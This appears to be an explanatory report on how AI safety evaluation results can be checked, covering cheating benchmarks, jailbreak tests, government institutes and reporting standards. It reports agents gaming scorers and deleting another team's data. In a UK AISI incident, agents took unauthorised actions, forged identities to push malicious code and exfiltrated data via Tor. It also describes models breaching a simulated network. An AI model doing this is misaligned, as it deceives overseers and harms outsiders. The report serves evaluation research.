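Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup launched in December 2026, publishes results from 17 benchmarks, including one that measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary the agent should respect, and reaching a goal in a way that undermines it. In one run, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another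 team was using.

GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports cheating rates of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Each figure is an average over the 25 scenarios. A model would score 0.8% if it cheated in a fifth of the runs of one scenario and never in the other 24. So changing one or two scenarios could reorder the models at the top, though it could not close the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%.

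Developers' own figures are not directly comparable with these rates. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data, so a developer cannot simply run the same scenarios and publish a competing figure. Figures from a developer's own tasks would also depend on how it defined cheating and looked for it.

Even on a public test, those choices can produce very different rates. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported a pass rate near 100% on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, without an audit for cheating. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 Cybench tasks and audited every run. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the time, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, so the pass rate without cheating was 26.1%. This shows how far an unaudited pass rate can overstate ability, though it doesn't show that Opus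 4.6 cheated in Anthropic's test.

Earlier audits of Cybench had found much less cheating. NIST, the US standards agency, found it in 0.3% of logs, and another study found it in 3.4% of successful runs. Kouremetis's 37.1% also counts only successful runs, so it isn't directly comparable with NIST's figure, which covers all runs. As a share of all runs, Kouremetis's figure is about 15% (0.371 × 41.5%), still some 50 times NIST's.

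Differences in models and in detection methods may each explain part of the remaining gap. NIST warns that its figures show what its tool detected and are not an absolute claim about any model. UK AISI counts an action as cheating if it goes outside the task's scope or breaks an explicit rule, so whether a web search for the solution counts would depend on how the task was written.

A tester can avoid much of this uncertainty by planting opportunities to cheat. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adds detectable shortcuts to tasks from an existing coding benchmark, so software can identify when a model takes one. Efroni released all the environments and records, so any developer can repeat the test. But developers may train future models on the published tasks, deliberately or by accident, and a low cheating rate would then be weaker evidence that a model doesn't cheat.

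### Hidden prompts at MLCommons

MLCommons, an industry consortium, has to balance these risks for competing companies. Its AILuminate safety benchmark has more than 24,000 prompts in each supported language, divided into a public practice set and a private official set. Because the official set is private, companies cannot prepare for its exact prompts. If a model does much better on the practice set than on the official set, its developer may have tuned it to the practice prompts.

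A related benchmark tests jailbreaks. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, whose co-authors include staff of Google DeepMind, Microsoft and NVIDIA, report its first complete results. They used 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of 11 kinds of harm, on eight models that anyone can download. Each model received the plain requests and then versions disguised with known jailbreak techniques. Several judge models, calibrated against human labels, graded the answers. The result is a "resilience gap":

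resilience gap = safe-response rate on plain requests − safe-response rate under attack

On average, unsafe responses rose from 11.08% on plain requests to 18.65% under attack, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. The gap varied widely between models, and the three smaller ones averaged about 21 points. If 7.57 is a simple average of all eight models, the other five had an average gap of about zero. Three of those five gave fewer unsafe responses under attack.

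Maple and colleagues suggest several explanations for these three models. The models may be robust, they may not have understood the disguised requests, or they may refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, harmful or not. The judges may also have made mistakes, as they tended to mark safe answers as unsafe. If a judge has the same error rates in both conditions, these false alarms cancel out, and the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by (TPR − FPR). For instance, with a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.1, a true gap of 10 points would appear as 8. If jailbreak wording itself causes extra false alarms, those don't cancel out, and they make the gap look too large.

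Outsiders would need the attack prompts and the answers to check this independently. MLCommons withholds the prompts, the templates, the code that disguises the requests and the detailed settings. Publishing them would help attackers and let developers train their models to resist those particular attacks. MLCommons keeps the evidence for authorised auditors and trusted researchers to review under controls, and everyone else has to trust the people with access. This restricted access is much like the confidential tier in the Oxford proposal for NeurIPS.

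Testing downloadable models makes secrecy easier because MLCommons can run them on its own computers, so the prompts never reach a developer's servers.

### Re-running a sample

When outsiders cannot see the materials, an appointed evaluator can still repeat some of the tests. Four researchers at the Vector Institute in Toronto propose this as part of a broader evaluation scheme in *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models, Agentic AI* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, September 2026). Everyone who submits results would include the raw scores, settings, confidence intervals and checks for whether the model had been trained on the test questions. An independent reviewer would examine each submission before it was accepted.

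An independent evaluator would then re-run 2% of the submissions. To re-run a test of an AI agent, the evaluator needs the version of the test environment, the task specification, the agent's configuration, the settings that control how it picks words, and the random seed (the number that starts the sequence of random choices). The sample would include every organisation at least once per cycle. The remaining re-runs would favour submissions close to a threshold, such as the one that gives a system the lowest safety rating if at least 20% of its actions are unsafe.

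If the new result fell outside the reported confidence interval, the evaluator would flag it. The submitter, the reviewer and the evaluator could take a disagreement to a "designated governance body", which would adjudicate using the recorded evidence and log the outcome. The proposal leaves open who would sit on this body and whether it could force a developer to correct a published claim. Raza and colleagues say the framework still needs empirical validation.

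A 2% sample would be too small for a field with few developers. Re-running one in every 50 submissions can cover every developer only if they average at least 50 submissions each. Ten developers with five submissions each would get one re-run between them.

The rule for flagging results also needs work. Raza and colleagues calculate the interval by repeatedly resampling the test questions, which shows how much the score might change with different questions. A re-run uses the same questions, so its score should usually be much closer to the reported one if the developer reported honestly. Suppose a developer reports a 92% refusal rate on 400 requests. The 95% interval is about 2.7 points either way, so a re-run that gave 90% would not be flagged, even if the developer had chosen the best of many runs. Comparing the two runs question by question would detect smaller differences. METR's comparison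 did this and found differences that would not have been visible from its confidence intervals alone.

### Finding an outlier laboratory

When a laboratory and an evaluator report different results, comparing the two does not show which of them made the mistake. In proficiency testing, which chemical and medical laboratories use routinely, an organiser gives many laboratories the same sample and compares their results. AI laboratories could do the same by all testing one fixed model checkpoint. Government institutes have already run joint tests of AI models.

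Imagine that seven laboratories each make 500 attempts to break the same model's safeguards. The organiser gives each result x a score

z = (x − m) / s

where m is the median result and s is a measure of the normal spread. By convention, a z beyond 2 in either direction is a warning, and one beyond 3 calls for an investigation. Here the median is 13%. The laboratories' distances from it have a median of 1 percentage point, and multiplying this by 1.48 makes it comparable with a standard deviation, so s is 1.48 points.

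| Laboratory | Attack success rate | z |
|---|---|---|
| A | 11% | −1.3 |
| B | 12% | −0.7 |
| C | 12% | −0.7 |
| D | 13% | 0 |
| E | 13% | 0 |
| F | 14% | 0.7 |
| G | 24% | 7.4 |

With 500 independent attempts at a 13% success rate, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points. The first six laboratories differ about as much as chance would predict, but G's result needs an explanation.

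The organiser has to use the median because an outlier distorts the ordinary mean and standard deviation. Using them here would give a mean of 14.1%, a standard deviation of 4.5 points and a score of only 2.2 for G. No laboratory among seven could reach 3 by that method, because the largest possible score is 6/√7, or about 2.3.

To find the cause, the organiser could ask all seven to score the same stored answers. If G's grades matched the others', its judge would not be the problem, and the next step would be to exchange harnesses.

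G might also be right, perhaps because its staff found a better attack while the other six used the standard ones. In that case, 24% would be the figure that matters for a claim about safeguards, and the median of 13% would be too reassuring. Proficiency testing identifies results that need an explanation, but the majority result isn't necessarily the correct one.

An organiser who knows the correct answer in advance can judge a laboratory more reliably. A chemist, for example, can prepare a sample with a known concentration. With tasks like Efroni's, the organiser of an AI comparison would know which runs took the planted shortcuts and could check whether each laboratory's cheating monitor found those runs. Answers carefully labelled by humans could be used to check judge models in the same way.

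### One tool, one error

When more testers use the same software, an error in it can affect more results. Suppose ten laboratories make independent errors with a standard deviation of 5 points. The error in their average has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, because many of the errors cancel. If they all use a scorer that gives scores 5 points too high, their average is also 5 points too high. A proficiency test would not reveal this, since every laboratory's result would be close to the median.

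For example, anyone who re-ran METR's tests and used the same analysis code would have reproduced its curve-fitting mistake. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), fixing the mistake lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20% but had a smaller effect on older ones, so it had distorted comparisons between models as well as the individual figures.

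Shared tools also make such errors easier to find and fix, because more people use the code and one correction can serve all of them. Generality Labs, a London nonprofit, maintains Inspect Evals, a shared collection of tests for Inspect. Its *inspect-evals 0.22.0* asks people who find a fault to upload logs that demonstrate it, though Generality Labs accepts code changes only from approved contributors. Laboratories that have kept their logs can often re-score old results after a correction.

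But fixing the code does not change the results already published with it. Li and colleagues note that benchmarks have no equivalent of the version rules and retirement notices common in software, so people keep citing them after they stop being valid. Laboratories would at least need to state which version of a test produced each result, so readers could tell which results a known fault affects.

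On balance, shared software is worth the risk for routine comparisons and repeat runs, where most of the current confusion comes from small differences in set-up. When a company will use a result to decide whether to release a model, agreement between two users of the same code is not enough. At least one of the laboratories should write its own scorer and choose its own tasks.

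## Government AI safety institutes

Few organisations outside the AI companies can build tests hard enough for the newest models, but some government institutes can. UK AISI spent five months on a single simulated company network for testing hacking ability. Its US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. Neither institute sells AI models, and both can draw on their governments' national security expertise, so they seem well suited to settling disputes over safety results. The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, also ran covert tests of chatbots in 2026.

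### How the institutes work

UK AISI began building its testing team in November 2023, when it was called the AI Safety Institute, and took its present name in February 2025. In October 2024, UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* described how the institute wanted to organise its tests. Automated tests would come first, taking one to two weeks including quality checks and a report. If the results were concerning or surprising, staff would spend a week or two working by hand to get stronger performance from the model and devising new attacks. In the most serious cases, specialists would examine the model for several weeks. They might also run an uplift study, which measures how much better people do a task with the AI than with existing tools such as internet search.

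Running automated tests before specialist review saves time, but specialists may never look at a dangerous ability that the tests miss. UK AISI listed this problem as an open scientific question. It also did not consider the science mature enough for independent tests to certify a system as safe.

UK AISI gets advanced models from the major developers under voluntary agreements, according to Shepparton News. UK AISI lists "voluntary collaborations" with Anthropic and OpenAI, a research agreement with Google DeepMind from December 2025, and a partnership with Microsoft from May 2026. These relationships can give it access that customers don't get, such as the ability to switch off the filters that normally block help with hacking. It doesn't need an agreement to test models that anyone can download.

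The institute publishes many of its results, much of its software and some accounts of its own mistakes. Part of its reasoning is harder to share, because working out how an ability could lead to harm often requires sensitive information about attackers and their methods.

CAISI is the US government's main point of contact for companies that want their models tested. It also assesses the AI of foreign adversaries. In late 2024, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute, it worked with its British counterpart to test an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

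### No power to compel

Neither institute claims the power to demand access to a model or overrule a developer's result. UK AISI says it wants to be a "constructive partner" to developers, and NIST describes CAISI's job as facilitating tests. If an institute's result conflicts with the developer's, the institute can publish its own and hope the developer responds. The European Commission, by contrast, has legal powers to test models.

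The US government changed its approach in 2026 but did not give CAISI such a power. On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which developers would engage with the government before releasing a model. The framework was due by August 1, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) explains that the order expressly disclaims any authority to require licences or advance approval for models. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House finalised the framework in August but did not release it. Outsiders therefore can't tell what developers agree to when they take part.

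The same order made the measurement of hacking ability more secret. According to *CAISI Letter* (Budd, 2026), which US senator Ted Budd sent to two White House officials, the Treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency must develop a classified process for measuring it. The NSA director decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. A classified result may help the government prepare for an attack, but it cannot settle a public dispute when even the developer may not see it.

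Budd wrote in response to press reports that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its test results. He supported the administration's security aims but asked it to let CAISI publish where possible. By November, the "tiny" center had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It also had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its staff were reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026).

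The Commerce Department has power over developers. Its export control directive led Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in 2026. But CAISI cannot use the department's power to make a developer correct a reported evaluation result.

### The Zero Energy test

UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) announced that two OpenAI models had broken into the hardest simulated network the institute had built. Zero Energy imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. UK AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cybersecurity authority, helped review the design. The builders had planted a weak route for models to find in earlier ranges, as such simulations are called, but did not plant one in Zero Energy.

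The network has three separately managed groups of Windows computers, for the company's offices, its system administrators and its researchers. According to Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, each model started on an attacker's computer with access to the network but no login details. Its only instruction was to recover the password hash of the main administrator account in the research group. A password hash is a scrambled form of a password that attackers can sometimes use in place of the password itself.

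| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |

An infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra. If the runs were independent, the true success rate on this range is, with 95% confidence, at least 78% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 76% for GPT-6 Astra. All 23 successes were on the same network, Zero Energy, so they show that the models can break into that network reliably but give much less information about how often the models would succeed on others.

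The models also had an unintended advantage. A mistake in the router's settings let them fake connections that seemed to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing computers. UK AISI says the models effectively started with a foothold in the network. The next version of the range will test outside and inside starts separately, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

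UK AISI says the results support OpenAI's view that both models meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for hacking (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). OpenAI defines two ways for a model to reach that threshold. It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws, of all severity levels, in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack from end to end against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. UK AISI's statement concerns the second of these.

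The evidence is strong for some parts of that definition and weaker for others. The models had only a high-level goal, and UK AISI had never before seen models in its ranges form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools in this way. "End to end" is more doubtful, because the router mistake let the models skip the first stage of a break-in. "Hardened" is also debatable. UK AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored login details because the feature did not work well on simulated machines. The software lacked the latest security updates, and no security team was watching for attacks.

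Re-running the test with the router fixed would show how much the mistake mattered. Until then, the test is good evidence of a dangerous ability but does not by itself prove that the models meet the definition. OpenAI has less reason to wait, because it would lose some business by rating a model too high but could expose the public to attacks by rating it too low.

Irregular, a security company that also tested GPT-6 Astra, reached a more cautious conclusion. It found that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but did not succeed against "fully hardened targets". Different targets, budgets or starting positions could explain why the model failed there and succeeded in Zero Energy. The two testers may also mean different things by "hardened". Weaker evasion may also help explain the difference. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded in 100% of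 the company's small tests of attacking networks and finding flaws, but in only 52% of those on evasion, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. Zero Energy had automated protection but no human defenders, so it probably demanded less evasion than a well-defended company would.

OpenAI had already given GPT-6.2 Astra the higher danger rating, so the case doesn't show how UK AISI would fare in a dispute with a developer. OpenAI assigned the rating when it launched the model in mid-November, a few days after UK AISI tested a pre-release version, and the public learned of the institute's evidence two weeks after the launch. Thesis9 adds that OpenAI launched the model with tighter safeguards against high-risk hacking requests. UK AISI tested without safeguards, so its result doesn't show whether those safeguards work.

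### CAISI's figures on DeepSeek

In September 2025, CAISI did contradict DeepSeek's favourable account of its own models, although DeepSeek is a Chinese developer and had not invited the test. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks, some public and some private. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises the results.

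CAISI found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the US models. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as leading US models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole login details. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the US models did. One US model performed about as well as DeepSeek's best model and cost 35% less.

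DeepSeek had published its own safety tests in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its paper on the R1 model. The paper covers six public safety benchmarks, in-house tests, several languages and jailbreaks. It gives results for R1 with and without the "risk control system", an external protection that DeepSeek runs around the model in its own service. For other companies' models, it gives only the combined performance of the model and any external protection.

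CAISI downloaded DeepSeek's models and ran them itself instead of testing DeepSeek's service, according to *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025). This makes the jailbreak comparison hard to interpret, because developers usually run models such as GPT-5 behind their own filters, which may partly explain the US figure. If a filter blocked nine in ten of DeepSeek's harmful answers, the rate would fall from 94% to about 9%, close to the US figure.

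The relevant figure depends on who is using the model. A company that downloads DeepSeek's model gets no filter unless it adds one, so CAISI's test reflects its situation well. Someone using DeepSeek's own app needs a test of the whole service. One of CAISI's four US models, gpt-oss, can also be downloaded, so a direct comparison with it would be fairer than the combined US figure.

Outside research supports the direction of the finding. *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (2025), an academic study published six months earlier, found that the models handled direct harmful requests well but that their safeguards were "brittle" under jailbreaking. It also found that R1 was riskier than DeepSeek's V3 and that safety differed greatly between Chinese and English.

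Critics objected to CAISI's motives as well as its methods. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford calls the evaluation a political "hit piece" and says there is no evidence of backdoors, spyware or data theft in DeepSeek's models. The point about evidence is a fair warning to readers who might assume the models spy on them, but it doesn't answer CAISI's main security results, which concern how easily an outside attacker can misuse or hijack the models.

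The objection about motives is stronger. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as a contest with "adversary AI" that showed American AI "dominates". CAISI itself was more careful, calling the results preliminary, acknowledging limitations in its methods, and saying that including a model did not imply it was better than any other, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags*. The choice of what to measure can also favour one side. NIST reports how often models repeated Chinese government narratives but gives no matching figure for narratives favoured by the US government.

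CAISI later published some results favorable to Chinese models, which suggests that it was not just reporting whatever made them look worst. NIST reports that in May 2026, CAISI found DeepSeek V4 more cost efficient than the most cost-competitive US model on five of seven benchmarks. In its assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, CAISI described the safeguards as mixed but potentially more resistant to jailbreaks and hijacking than those of other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated. NIST also cautions in that assessment that users who run such a model themselves can get around its safeguards. CAISI's measurements therefore deserve more trust than the political statements about them, but its mandate still determines which countries' models it examines most closely.

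### Joint testing

If several countries' institutes run the same test, no single government controls the result. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes, held a joint exercise on AI agents, which UK AISI announced in July 2025. Singapore's institute led tests of fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and UK AISI led tests of hacking. The Singapore-led part covered nine languages and measured how safely models behaved as agents and how well models could judge agents' behaviour.

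Because agent testing was so new, the organisers were more interested in problems with the methods than in the scores. They therefore did not aim to give an official verdict on the models.

Testing the judge models was essential for comparing languages. If a judge misses more unsafe behaviour in one language, the agent looks safer in that language, just as uneven errors can make one of two equally safe models look safer. Two institutes that each tested the agent in a different language could then disagree about it even though both ran the test correctly.

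Two institutes that tested similar models with different methods reached similar results. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind leading US models. UK AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 matched leading closed models released four to seven months before them. The estimates may differ because UK AISI measured only hacking, while CAISI used nine benchmarks in five fields, including mathematics and natural sciences. Both institutes place DeepSeek well under a year behind the leaders, which is precise enough for many policy decisions, but a rule that applied only to models less than six months behind would need a more precise estimate.

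The two institutes also tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 together and concluded that it trailed the leading closed US models in hacking. A joint test lets each institute use the other's skills, but it produces one shared result, so readers can't see whether the institutes would have disagreed if they had worked separately.

Common rules are still at an early stage. The network met again in Seoul in July 2026, and NIST says it has published a list of key practices and open questions.

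### When the official tester makes the mistake

The router error in Zero Energy had no consequences outside the test. Four months earlier, mistakes in another UK AISI test contributed to the incident in which Claude Mythos 5 targeted real people and organisations. AISI describes that incident in its *Incident Report* (2026), which Cyber Daily dates to August 4.

UK AISI compared an old hacking range with a new one in 122 runs using seven models. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to persuade the project's maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. UK AISI found no evidence of lasting harm, but acknowledged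 that in several cases little more than human vigilance had prevented it.

The actions began on July 25, and UK AISI discovered them on July 28, when its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. No system was monitoring the test itself as it ran. UK AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because this had not seemed necessary.

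Other faults affected what the test could measure. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made agents believe they could not solve the task without exceeding its limits. An agent that gave up for that reason would have looked less capable than it was. One agent also left public messages offering to cooperate with others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts and files it had left behind. The runs were therefore not independent, so the usual formulas for chance variation do not apply to each model's rate of misbehavior.

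UK AISI responded by requiring a specific reason for giving a test internet access, introducing live monitoring, and adding checks that tasks can be solved as intended. Internet access was off throughout the Zero Energy test. The institute also planned an outside review by METR, which it chose itself, as a developer does when it invites an evaluator. The two were still working out the review's scope when the institute published the report.

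The incident weakens the assumption that a number is more reliable simply because a government produced it. But UK AISI's response counts in its favour. It stopped the runs within an hour of the alert, notified the people and organisations affected, and published an account that others could criticise.

### Institutes as referees

Government institutes have two advantages that private evaluators would struggle to match. They can use secret information about what attackers can do, which helps them judge whether a test resembles a real threat. They also have no product to sell and do not need fees from developers. UK AISI also has a large technical team and close relationships with most of the leading companies. Its results are among the best evidence available on what a model can do.

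UK AISI's relationships with developers are also a weakness, because it needs their consent to test unreleased models. A company that expects an unwelcome finding could delay access or end the arrangement. The institute has published unwelcome findings before, including a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5, but developers do not have to change a system card or postpone a release in response to its reports.

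CAISI is less suited to act as a public referee. It has few staff, has changed its name twice in under two years, and no longer publishes its research. A future administration could reverse these changes as easily as this one made them. Even then, Chinese developers would have little reason to accept CAISI's verdicts while the officials above it describe Chinese AI products as enemy technology. American developers might distrust a Chinese government institute for the same reason.

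Pairing institutes from different countries could reduce some of these problems, especially if each wrote its own test and they then compared results. UK AISI published the joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July 2026, several weeks after reports that CAISI had to stop publishing. A partner abroad can therefore keep some findings public when one government becomes more secretive. This protection would be dependable only if the institutes agreed in advance that each could publish without the other's permission.

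## Reporting standards and registries

Outsiders often can't check a published result because the report leaves out how the tester obtained it. For example, Meta's LLaMA 65B has published scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the gap to the testers' use of different harnesses, which the scores alone don't reveal.

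Reporting standards list the details an outsider needs in order to check an evaluation score, such as the model version, the harness and budget, how the tester scored the answers, and how much the score varied between runs. They also include what score would have led the developer to a different conclusion, which an outsider needs in order to check the safety claim. In a registry, the developer records some of these details before the test so that it can't choose them after seeing the result.

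### STREAM

The most detailed standard for reporting safety evaluations is STREAM. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues wrote it after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. The first version, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), covers question-based tests of chemical and biological abilities and has 28 criteria in six categories.

| Category | Criteria | What the developer must report |
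|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The attacker and attack in question, the scores that would show a dangerous ability to be present or absent, and a sample question |
| Construction and scoring | 9 | The number and format of questions, who wrote the answer key, who or what graded the answers, and how far graders agreed |
| Elicitation | 3 | The model version, the safeguards that were active, and the prompts, tools and budget |
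| Model performance | 3 | Average or best scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Comparison | 5 | How people did on the same test and under what conditions, or why there is no human comparison |
| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion, what would have overturned it, a forecast, the time staff had to consider the results, and any disagreements |

A report earns one point for each criterion it meets and half a point for each it partly meets. All the information must be in one document. A developer can withhold dangerous details without losing points if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and publishes that body's statement about them.

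STREAM measures only the quality of reporting. A report on a badly designed test can get full marks if it contains enough detail for a reader to see the test's flaws.

The hardest criterion to meet may be stating what would have overturned the conclusion. In an invented example, a developer tells UK AISI and CAISI before testing that it will raise a model's risk level if at least three of five conditions hold. These include the model beating the average human expert on at least two benchmarks and raising novices' success rate by at least 30 percentage points. For full credit, the report must say whether the developer registered its conditions publicly or with a credible third party. Internal thresholds like those OpenAI mentioned to METR during the gpt-oss review would not count unless a credible outsider had seen them.

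*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It used 23 criteria rather than STREAM's 28, probably because some of the 28 are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading. Eight of the 23 were each fully met by at least one report, and another eight were each partly met by at least one. No report met the other seven, which included full details of elicitation and concrete conditions that would have falsified the conclusion.

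Individual tests met fewer criteria than these combined results suggest. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to its best-documented test. The equivalent figures were 11 of 23 for Claude 4 and 5 of 19 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

In its o3 report, OpenAI named the version of a virology test it used but did not say that this version could hide an improvement, which could have misled readers about the model's progress. Each question in that version has a single correct option, and both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%. SecureBio, which created the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must identify every correct option. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Both models may have been close to the highest score the easier version could measure.

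Reed and colleagues examined only three reports, all from before STREAM existed, and chose companies that already disclosed a lot. Their scores are a starting point for comparison and may be out of date. They had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed, and the 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 is consistent with that. For the RNA task, the card gives the human comparison group, the number of attempts, the budget and the thresholds, all of which STREAM requires.

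### OpenAI's list

In its May 2026 playbook, OpenAI proposes six things that an outside evaluator's report should contain:

- the claim, such as a comparison between models or an estimate of the most a model can do
- the content of the test
- the tested system, including its tools, harness and safeguards
- the budget in tokens, attempts, time and money
- the methods of elicitation
- the checks for problems that could make the result invalid

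The last item is the main addition to STREAM, which has no separate criterion for cheating, sandbagging or evaluation awareness. OpenAI proposes that evaluators explain how they looked for each problem and how confirmed cases affected the score. A reader would then know, for instance, whether evaluators counted cheating as failure when they calculated a time horizon. The list also suits evaluations of AI agents better than STREAM does, since it covers retries and the expected cost of a success.

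OpenAI's reporting list omits several things that STREAM requires: a comparison with human performance, the conditions that would overturn the conclusion, and an account of disagreements among the people who interpreted the result. OpenAI also wrote the list for outside evaluators, so it does not commit the company to the same detail in its own system cards. The best standard would combine the two lists.

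### Results with and without safeguards

Both lists require the tester to say which safeguards were active. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) goes further and argues that developers should test every model both with and without its safeguards. At the time, most companies reported only one of the two.

To illustrate the argument, researchers gave four models the questions from a public test of chemistry knowledge, then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make.

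| Model | Correct answers | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

Judged only by their knowledge scores, GPT-4o and o1 would look equally dangerous, although GPT-4o complied far more often. If the safeguards on o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro failed, o1 would probably give an attacker more help, even though the compliance figures make the two models look equally safe.

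These models are now old. FAR.AI had no access to versions without safeguards, so it used questions mild enough that the models would answer them even with safeguards in place. The argument still applies to newer models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, which UK AISI tested without safeguards in Zero Energy.

McCaslin and colleagues point out that o1 scored higher with safeguards than without them in two chemical and biological tests. Training a model not to refuse can damage its abilities, so a developer that tests only the version without safeguards may underestimate the danger. This is another reason to publish both results.

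### How much developers disclose

Most developers disclose much less than these standards require. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic scorecard, gave companies an average of 40 out of 100. It covers much more than safety, including training data and how people use the models.

Such scores depend heavily on what the scorers count. The index gave xAI 14 points, but *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) placed the company among the leaders, at about 80%. The paper used language models to judge how complete the published documentation was, with safety evaluation and critical risks making up 45% of the score. Neither of xAI's scores shows whether an outsider could check a particular test result.

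Developers' promises about future tests are also limited. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which gave OpenAI 25% on third-party replication, also scored companies' commitments to share their evaluation results. Anthropic received 77%, OpenAI and Microsoft 64%, Google DeepMind 43%, and the lowest scorer 0%. All 12 companies scored 0% on promising to let outside evaluators report independently and without suppression. Since that assessment in December 2025, Anthropic has given up its veto over evaluators' conclusions but kept its right to redact evidence.

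Chinese developers have published very few safety results. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models that nine leading companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. Only 31 had a published safety result that SemiAnalysis could match to the specific model, and only nine of those results were available at or before launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 models. The remaining 13 presumably had some disclosure but no result that could be matched to a specific model.

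A result that appears months after launch can't inform the first users. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* reports that DeepSeek released its v3.2 model without any apparent safety testing beforehand. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) praised several safety practices that Chinese rules require, including incident reporting. But the companies may have run tests and kept the results private, so SemiAnalysis's count measures what the public can see and may be a poor measure of how much testing took place.

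### Registering a test in advance

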